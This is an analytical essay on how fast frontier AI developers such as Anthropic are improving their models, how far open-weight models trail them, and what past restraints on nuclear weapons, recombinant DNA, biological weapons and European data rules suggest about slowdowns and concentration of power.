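Restricted release falls between keeping a model internal and releasing it to everyone. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview with restricted access on 7 April 2026, though METR and AISI could both evaluate it. On 26 June, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that freely available models had already made the dispute over who should have access irrelevant. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just issued a warning about AI-assisted attacks. Uren took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep such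 capabilities from malicious users.

Uren was probably somewhat early. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. By that estimate, an open-weight model from July would have matched a closed model from March at the latest, but Mythos Preview came out in April.

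But the restriction did not keep the capability scarce for long. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI has produced the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where models practise attacks. Anthropic's model dates from June and Moonshot published its weights in November, so limiting access to Mythos 5 could have given defenders about five months before anyone with enough hardware could run a comparable model. Anthropic's own lead was longer, because it already had more capable models than Mythos 5.

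### How fast research is going inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside study of research speed at a frontier developer. METR put the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff inside the company between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

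METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report some disagreement within METR's team.

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The analysts fit one line to scores before a chosen date and another to scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first. Bot Mutiny gives METR's result as 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

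The estimated acceleration depends heavily on the date chosen for the break. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows that a break at Claude Opus 4.5 gives slopes of 15.5 and 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86, whereas the break at Opus 4.6 gave a ratio of 4.28. Very few models follow the later break, so one unusually strong release can strongly affect the slope after it. METR's own figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices.

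When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Anthropic may also have been pulling away from its rivals, but their scores in October make a large divergence unlikely. That month, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's public index, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with another Anthropic model at 166 points.

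METR's comparison period, which starts in March 2024, was itself a time of fast progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length. If both estimates are right, Anthropic is now improving its models at more than three times the frontier's pace in 2022 and 2023. That figure is crude because it multiplies results from two different indices.

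METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the recent acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and thought that other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled and AI supplies 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. If its true pace is only 1.3 times the old one, AI adds about a quarter of the old pace.

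METR also warned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Epoch AI found acceleration on all but one of its measures, and suggests the exception may be due to developers not focusing their recent reinforcement learning on working with few attempts and no tools. So part of the speed-up may reflect where companies direct their training. This does little to ease concerns about hacking or automated programming, since both consist largely of work a computer can check.

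### From faster models to faster researchers

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

Models improve because developers use more training compute and because better algorithms get more out of it. Let σ be the share of ordinary progress that comes from algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate and algorithms improve m times as fast, overall progress runs at

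(1 − σ) + σm

times the ordinary pace. For this to equal 2, m must be 1 + 1/σ, which is 3 if algorithms supply half of progress and 2.5 if they supply two thirds. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3, widened to 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size and cause of the speed-up.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that output grows with the square root of each. If experiment compute stays the same, algorithms would then need four to nine times as much effective labour to improve two to three times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that about ten times as much labour is needed. Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold speed-up from internal models.

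The estimate of required labour depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance. If output grows with labour to the power a, multiplying output by m requires m^(1/a) times as much labour. For m between 2 and 3, that is 2.8 to 5.2 times as much if a is two thirds, but 8 to 27 times if a is one third. METR's estimate of overall progress doesn't determine which exponent is right.

A separate calculation uses Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), also of METR, infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided each line was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. If output grew with the square root of code and nothing else changed, eight times the code would give about 2.8 times the research. The figure would be lower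 if agents wrote long-winded code, and it is impossible to tell from the line count alone whether they do.

Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what questions Anthropic had given its employees about productivity and how long they had spent answering. It also urged the company to state its own view precisely, or to say so if it did not take the survey very seriously.

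Even the lower estimates matter for concentrated power. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably could not have sped up this much by hiring any number of people, because a larger team doesn't make each person think or read faster. If that is right, a rival without comparable models can't make up the difference by hiring more people.

Anthropic has begun to publish a snapshot of its three proposed measures of pace. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from the share of research that AI performs and projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the last and hardest parts of research will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though staff had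 described "signs of life".

Compute allocation may be a more useful measure for pacing, because a company can cut the share of compute it uses for capabilities without giving up chips or customers. Anthropic expects all three measures to shift if companies coordinate a slowdown, and it plans to let embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor the measures. This monitoring would matter most for compute allocation, because a company decides for itself what to call research.

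### What Anthropic's redactions hide

METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

The missing evidence includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up, according to Cotra. It also includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR reported finding no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further. That finding supports the most alarming forecasts, but it is one of the hardest to assess because outsiders can't check whether METR looked at compute for experiments, data, or the time training runs take.

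Anthropic's public report in August said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with the estimate more likely to be too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. It thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

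The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that the company reaches when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already passed this threshold. In the filing for its planned stock-market listing, the company said it "may imminently meet" it. The published benchmark data cannot show whether Anthropic has reached the threshold, because the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate.

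Anthropic voluntarily gave METR access, and outsiders know more as a result. Mowshowitz praises the company for this and also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full evidence. Congress could read it in confidence, which would address Anthropic's stated concern about helping rivals.

### How far behind the followers are

Analysts calculate a follower's lag by finding the earliest leading model that scored at least as high as the follower's model and counting the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

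How far open-weight models trail depends on what the test measures. Epoch AI found in May that they had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, on its general index since January. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the cybersecurity performance of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with that of earlier closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average general lag of about three months from October 2025, and a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

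| Source | Date | What it compares | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Combined test scores | 93 days (Kimi), 177 days (Ergo) |

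DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 appear in both general and hacking comparisons. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind and GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind. AISI put the two models four to seven months behind on hacking tasks. An average over many tests can therefore understate how far a model trails in a field where a lead is dangerous.

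Open-weight models also lag further on private tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found these models eight to ten months behind when the test data was private and four to six months behind when it was public. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, or choose their training to suit a well-known test. The private figure is probably the better guide to performance on unfamiliar work, though the comparison predates the late-2026 models and the two sets of benchmarks may also differ in subject.

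A single release can shift these series sharply, so a sudden change in the lag may reflect only one company's model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds the widest lag, nearly ten months, at the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* finds the smallest lag around the release of DeepSeek R1 one month later.

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese, and the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Despite these controls, China's best open model trails by no more than about three months on Raschka's measure, and it is 84 days ahead of Amazon's. The controls may still have slowed Moonshot, since nobody can observe what it would have built with more chips. A follower can also save compute through distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's output. Copying a capability this way takes less compute than discovering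 it, but it is little evidence that the follower could take the lead.

### Where benchmark gaps mislead

The leaders' advantage can look small when measured in months. Epoch's average gap of 8 points took about four months to close, but it was similar to the whole difference between OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in spring 2026. OpenAI had needed twice as long to make that much progress.

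Benchmarks also usually compare individual models, but power depends partly on how many copies someone can run. If two companies have equally capable models, the one that can run a hundred times as many agents is more powerful. Developers of closed models may have a further advantage that standard tests don't measure. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that they will gain from training directly on user feedback, which a developer can't collect when other people run its model on their own machines.

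In other cases, the measured gap overstates how long the leader's capabilities will remain exclusive to it. When a browser maker publishes a security fix, attackers can work out the flaw from the change before users receive the update. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could do this unaided for six releases of Firefox, a browser with more than 200 million users, for about $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this as a controlled test, so it harmed nobody outside it.

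GLM-5.3 was then six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, but this was no obstacle, because an attacker only needs a model good enough for the target. The leader has little extra power over targets that second-best models can already break. Its advantage is that it can break targets no other model can, and can find and fix flaws before followers exploit them. Wider access to strong models therefore weakens a monopoly but also gives more people the means to attack. AISI points out that people can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and that the developer cannot recall it.

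### Who has the compute and the money

Countries differ more in compute than in model scores. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. China's best open models lag by a few months. Companies can rent chips in other countries, so the compute figures don't show who controls the chips, but they suggest that China's developers would struggle to run as many agents as their American rivals, even with equally good models.

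No single developer dominates the industry. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The fictional company OpenBrain in *AI 2027* has 20 per cent before the government merges its rivals into it and 50 per cent afterwards. A merger of all five real developers would have come close to 50 per cent.

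These shares can change quickly. Additions to the world's AI capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. At that rate, about half of all AI compute is less than nine months old, so whoever buys most of the new chips soon has a much larger share. If a developer with 12.5 per cent of the world's compute quadrupled its own in a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, its share would rise to 20 per cent. Epoch expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to keep growing faster than the world's in 2026.

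Revenue pays for some of this growth. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. The annualised rate for 2026 had reached eightfold by May. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If two companies started with equal revenue and grew at those rates, one would have about three times the other's revenue after a year. However, a few strong months are a poor basis for an annual forecast, and Todd was unsure whether Anthropic could keep up its pace.

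Developers behind the leader limit how much it gains from its lead, even if they never overtake it. Todd thinks fierce competition from open models keeps prices below the value customers get. If customers can switch to a much cheaper model that is four months old, the leader earns less from its lead and has less to spend on chips. A company that keeps its best model for research avoids that pressure as long as it can pay for compute some other way.

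### Catching up with an accelerating leader

Evidence that followers are close behind is compatible with evidence that leaders are accelerating. Epoch put the average lag at three months in October 2025, roughly when Anthropic's acceleration began. If the closed frontier had then doubled its speed while open-weight developers kept to the ordinary pace, the capability gap a year later would have been 3 + 24 − 12 = 15 months of ordinary progress. A leader moving at twice the ordinary pace covers that in 7.5 months, so the lag would have grown to 7.5 months. With METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 instead of 2, it would have grown to about 5.6 months.

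On general measures, followers are 3–4 months behind the leaders in 2026. AISI's estimate of the lag in cybersecurity also fell, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, and its later test suggested that the gap had stayed about the same since. The tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but followers have evidently sped up as well, and so far no developer has anything like the runaway lead in *AI 2027*.

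The capability gap has kept growing, however. When progress is twice as fast as usual, a three-month lag equals six months of ordinary progress. If the leading company also uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, its staff are five months ahead of the followers, which equals ten months of ordinary progress. A laboratory that uses AI for research benefits from this whole gap, while its customers benefit only from the models it has released.

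How quickly followers catch up may also depend on how open the leaders are. If followers advance mainly by copying released models, a longer release delay would slow them down, and their recent record would be a poor guide to their future progress. If they have their own sources of progress, including AI that speeds up their research, a delay would mostly give them time to catch up. Published test scores aren't enough to determine which is the case. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and the lag figures leave out any unreleased models Chinese developers have.

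A developer could publish the date its staff first used each model without revealing how it built the model. Outsiders could then calculate how long the company held each model before release, instead of guessing, and add that time to the lag between public models.

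## What past slowdowns did to safety and to concentration

Nobody has yet slowed frontier AI for long enough to show what happens to these gaps, so the evidence has to come from other technologies. Governments and scientists have tried to restrain nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and biological weapons, and a European privacy law shows how one rule changed a market. The questions for each case are who slowed down, who checked, what people learned in the time gained, and who ended up with more power.

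Five cases are far too few for statistics. Even if restraint were equally likely to concentrate power or spread it, at least four of the five cases would have the same result 37.5 per cent of the time. Two of the cases also concern the same weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, treat the early nuclear negotiations as a single observation that one large shock could have changed. They recommend studying how the decisions were made and giving less weight to the outcome.

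### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. A group of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed that a United Nations agency own the raw materials for bombs and do all the dangerous work itself, because they thought inspections alone would not be enough. The agency would spread its plants across several countries so that no one country would get them all if the scheme collapsed.

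Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a tougher version on 14 June. He offered that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once an adequate system of control was working (speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban atomic weapons first, before setting up controls, and destroy them within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

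The sequencing problem is that whoever moves first is exposed if the other side then stops. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted it to give up both before he decided whether to continue. The United States could then have quit and kept both the Soviet secrets and all its own bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have lost its bombs before it could be confident that the Soviet Union wasn't building any.

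Some invented numbers show how this can block a deal that both sides want. Suppose a completed deal is worth 10 to the Soviet Union, which loses 6 if it reveals its mines and plants and the United States then quits. If p is the probability that the United States keeps its word, the Soviet Union should go first only if

10p > 6(1 − p)

so p must be above 37.5 per cent. If the completed deal is worth 6 to the United States, and disarming first would cost it 10 if the Soviet Union cheated, it needs to be more than 62.5 per cent sure of the Soviet Union. When each gives the other a 30 per cent chance of keeping its word, neither goes first.

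Dividing the exchange into ten equal steps, with each side waiting for the other's reply before taking the next one, would cut the possible loss to a tenth and the required levels of trust to about 6 and 14 per cent. But while a country can hand over its bombs a few at a time, it has to reveal a factory's location all at once. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where to strike, and Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that both governments would have accepted.

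Better sequencing might not have saved the plan. The historian David Holloway recounts in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In November 1946 Stalin approved adding international inspection to the Soviet proposal, but the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb. Many American officials were also half-hearted about the plan, because they expected to keep their monopoly for years. The Commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented its adoption.

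Nobody had slowed down in the meantime. The number of atomic bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. By 1959, nuclear arsenals had passed 10,000 weapons. The case is therefore evidence about why a slowdown may never start, but it provides no evidence about what one would achieve.

The atomic bomb also shows how badly a country can misjudge its lead. In September 1944 two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. General Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought Soviet industry was too backward for that. Many officials were so confident that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. The first Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima and surprised most American intelligence and military planners. Amodei's proposal that democracies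 slow down by no more than their lead over China would require a more accurate estimate of the lead than those officials had.

If the plan had succeeded, it would have concentrated power in the international authority. Baruch wanted the authority to have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives, and to hold the "great power inherent in possession of leadership in knowledge". He argued that it would otherwise fail to recognise illegal work. A Soviet adviser, the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, expected any such body to be American in practice. An AI regulator would need similar expertise to recognise dangerous research, on top of its control over compute and permits.

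The nuclear case most resembles AI in that rivals distrust each other and shared knowledge can't be taken back. But Zaidi and Dafoe note that governments controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies lead in AI, which already has great commercial value and is easier for newcomers to enter. Nuclear work was easier to detect because it needed rare materials and ended in highly visible tests. More nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate, while AI has no obvious point at which a further lead stops being useful.

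Inspectors might also have less time to notice a violation in AI development than in nuclear weapons development. Baruch thought that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might need 12 months to produce a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret. An AI developer working at twice the ordinary pace would make 12 months of ordinary progress in six.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

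The next major attempt, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, did not require the leaders to disarm first. The text, reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These states are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. The five promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate on disarmament in good faith, but the treaty sets no deadline. All members may share in civilian nuclear technology.

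The treaty thus slowed countries without nuclear weapons while leaving those that had them free to continue. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them at the time and nine have them today, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. No country has built a bomb while under the treaty's inspections, and North Korea withdrew three years before its first test. But Kennedy may have been too pessimistic, and the spread he feared might not have happened even without the treaty.

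CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* covers 13 statistical studies, of which six link the treaty to less proliferation and seven find mixed results or no significant relationship. In the 2016 study that CSIS considers the most advanced, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared members with non-members that looked similar, including in how likely they were to ratify. They put the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members.

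But countries chose whether to join the treaty, and those with no nuclear ambitions had the least reason to refuse. Suppose the treaty has no effect, and that each year ambitious countries have an 8 per cent chance of pursuing weapons and others a 1 per cent chance. If a tenth of the members and four fifths of the non-members are ambitious, the average rates are 1.7 and 6.6 per cent, which is close to the gap in the study. Fuhrmann and Lupu matched countries to remove this bias, but governments hide their ambitions, so some of it may remain. The remaining bias would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. The treaty probably did slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but nobody can say by how much.

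Inspectors also learned from their failures. In 1991 coalition forces in Iraq found a hidden nuclear programme that had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, and was perhaps less than a year from a test. The IAEA had concentrated on checking whether countries' declarations were correct. After Iraq it also undertook to check whether they were complete, though it still largely missed a Syrian site that Israel bombed in 2007. AI evaluators who test only the models a developer gives them have the same problem, because they can't detect a model the developer has kept back.

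Critics who say the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenches the five recognised nuclear-weapon states can point to its text. A country that first tested in 1967 or later can gain that status only through an amendment, and any amendment needs the votes of all five. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so other members can no longer press the five to disarm by threatening to let it expire. American and Soviet arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s and have since shrunk by more than four fifths, but all five countries still have nuclear weapons.

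Enforcement also depends on powerful countries, because the treaty has no enforcement mechanism. At the review conference in spring 2026, Iran complained that two nuclear-armed states, the United States and Israel, had attacked its inspected facilities. The American delegation insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never have nuclear weapons. The conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes all three failures to regional disputes, so they are weak evidence that resentment of the five recognized nuclear powers is undoing the treaty.

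Whether the treaty was worth this inequality depends on the alternative. If 25 countries had acquired nuclear weapons, power would have been spread more evenly, but more governments could have started a nuclear war.

The treaty is relevant to AI because rivals made it together. China's first nuclear test in 1964 surprised both superpowers, and they began to cooperate on stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Leading AI developers, or their governments, might likewise find it easier to agree on limits for followers than on limits for themselves. But those limits would be harder to enforce than the treaty's, because would-be nuclear powers needed large plants and years of work, whereas AI followers are a few months behind and can download open-weight models. The treaty could also offer nuclear energy to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. In AI, the model people want to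 buy often has the dangerous capability too, so there is less to offer in exchange.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists briefly halted some research on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different sources. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in the journal *Science* that asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiments. The first might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. No law required anyone to comply, but no serious violation came to light.

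In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with graded rules. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be. For many experiments, researchers also had to use bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this scheme into conditions for its research grants.

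In the seven months gained, scientists agreed on rules but produced little evidence about how dangerous the work was. That evidence came later, while research continued under the rules. In one series of tests, scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found the bacteria far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its rules in stages from the late 1970s. This sequence fits Bostrom's assumption that safety research goes fastest once there is a working system to study. It also suggests that a brief halt in AI development could help people agree on safeguards, even if it were too short to show whether the safeguards were necessary.

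The scientists kept much of the power to regulate themselves. The organisers left biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, and Congress never passed the laws that some of its members proposed. But in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, and then allowed them with extra safeguards.

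The rules also affected competition among groups trying to make bacteria produce human insulin. A Harvard team was working with natural human genetic material, so it had to travel to a high-security laboratory in England in 1978. The young company Genentech used chemically synthesised DNA, which did not need such containment, and was the first to succeed, that same year. It did not gain a lasting monopoly on the method, partly because Stanford University licensed the basic patent to hundreds of companies.

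As with AI today, the biologists who raised the alarm in 1974 were themselves the experts, and they did not know how large the risk was. Compliance was also hard to check, because the experiments fitted in an ordinary laboratory. But only a small community could do the work, most of it depended on public grants, and scientists wanted to publish their results, which would have exposed anyone who broke the halt. An AI company can profit from a model without publishing anything about it. The biologists also lost little by waiting, since Genentech did not yet exist. A seven-month halt today would interrupt companies competing for tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

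### The Biological Weapons Convention

A government that keeps its results secret has no scientific reputation to protect. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar, and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action.

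The United States had already given up its biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical company. The Soviet programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people.

The first strong clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Western experts disagreed about the cause for years. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Two years later, the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site. Western governments first learned how large the programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat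 scientist who defected to Britain in 1989.

By Fudenberg and Koh's formula for secret cheating, the Soviet Union gained 14 years of work on biological weapons if other countries took from 1975 to 1989 to discover the violation. It still gained little power over them, because a secret weapon can't deter anyone and using it would reveal the violation. A secret lead in AI would be more useful, because a developer could apply it to research or finance without telling anyone where the results came from.

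Governments later spent years negotiating to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose defence work and companies' trade secrets. Anthropic's redactions of METR's report reflect a similar conflict between openness and confidentiality.

This case most resembles AI in how hard violations are to detect. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can look much alike from outside, and so can a data centre that serves customers and one that trains a forbidden model. Inspectors could locate data centres by their size and heavy electricity use, but finding the buildings is only part of checking an agreement. The Soviet programme was also large, and outsiders still missed its scale. The commercial pressures differ because biological weapons had no civilian market, while AI companies would have to give up income to comply.

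### Web vendors after Europe's data protection law

None of these cases includes a measurement of how market share changed. The best evidence on that comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a much milder rule that limits how organisations use personal data. The GDPR was not intended to slow a technology, but its effects can be used to test whether rules favour large firms.

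In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and social media tools. A visitor's browser contacts these vendors' servers when it loads a page, so an outsider can see which vendors a site uses. The researchers chose more than 27,000 sites from lists of the most popular in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. They visited these sites repeatedly during 2018, appearing to be a user in France, and compared the vendors in use before and after GDPR enforcement began on 25 May.

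| Change from before the GDPR | One week after enforcement began | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all vendors | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among all vendors | +17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Three quarters of the drop in vendor use came within two days of the deadline. Concentration rose because sites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook. A large vendor can gain share this way without winning new customers. If a site has one large vendor and nine small ones and drops two of the small ones, the large vendor's share of its contracts rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent.

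Sites may have thought the large vendors had better products or carried less legal risk. Concentration rose whether or not a site asked visitors for consent, so visitors' choices do not seem to explain the increase.

The size of the possible fines may also have mattered. A fine can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, so a company that earns 5 per cent of its revenue in the EU could lose 80 per cent of a year's EU revenue. Sites with a small but positive share of EU visitors cut more vendors than sites with a large share. Johnson and colleagues tentatively attribute this difference to fines being based on worldwide revenue.

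The rebound is harder to explain. Regulators issued few fines in 2018 and did not fine anyone in this industry until December 2020, so sites may have concluded that they could safely bring vendors back. But vendor use had also been growing for more than a decade, and the law reached so many countries that the researchers had no clean comparison group. The figures for the first week are therefore more reliable than those for December. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness*, a 2023 review, cites the 17 per cent rise and concludes that small and medium-sized firms are increasingly at a disadvantage. The figure doesn't support that conclusion, because the overall rise had disappeared within about seven months. The study that produced the figure also measured market shares but not prices, so it can't show whether the large vendors used their position to charge more.

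Businesses that buy AI might react much as these websites did. If a safety law made them liable for the models they use, they might drop small suppliers and keep OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, even if the law treated every developer alike. The effect could last longer in AI, because a developer that loses customers also has less money for chips and may be unable to recover when enforcement weakens.

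The comparison is poor in other ways. Thousands of websites made these choices in public, so researchers could count them, while a handful of AI companies decide in private how to use their best models. Companies also had two years after the GDPR passed before it was enforced. Frontier AI changes so much in two years that lawmakers would have to write rules for systems nobody had built yet.

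## What developers, critics, governments and the public say

Past slowdowns offer little to learn from, so people who argue about the speed of AI rely heavily on testimony, and almost everyone who gives it has something to gain or lose. Testimony is fair evidence of what people believe, or want others to believe, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous AI is. If speakers lose nothing by making a statement, it doesn't reveal much about what they believe either. Suppose that 80 per cent of chief executives who fear their own technology would call for a slowdown, and so would 60 per cent of those who only want good publicity. If a listener thought the two kinds equally common, hearing a chief executive make such a call should raise the listener's confidence that the executive is afraid from 50 to only 57 per cent.

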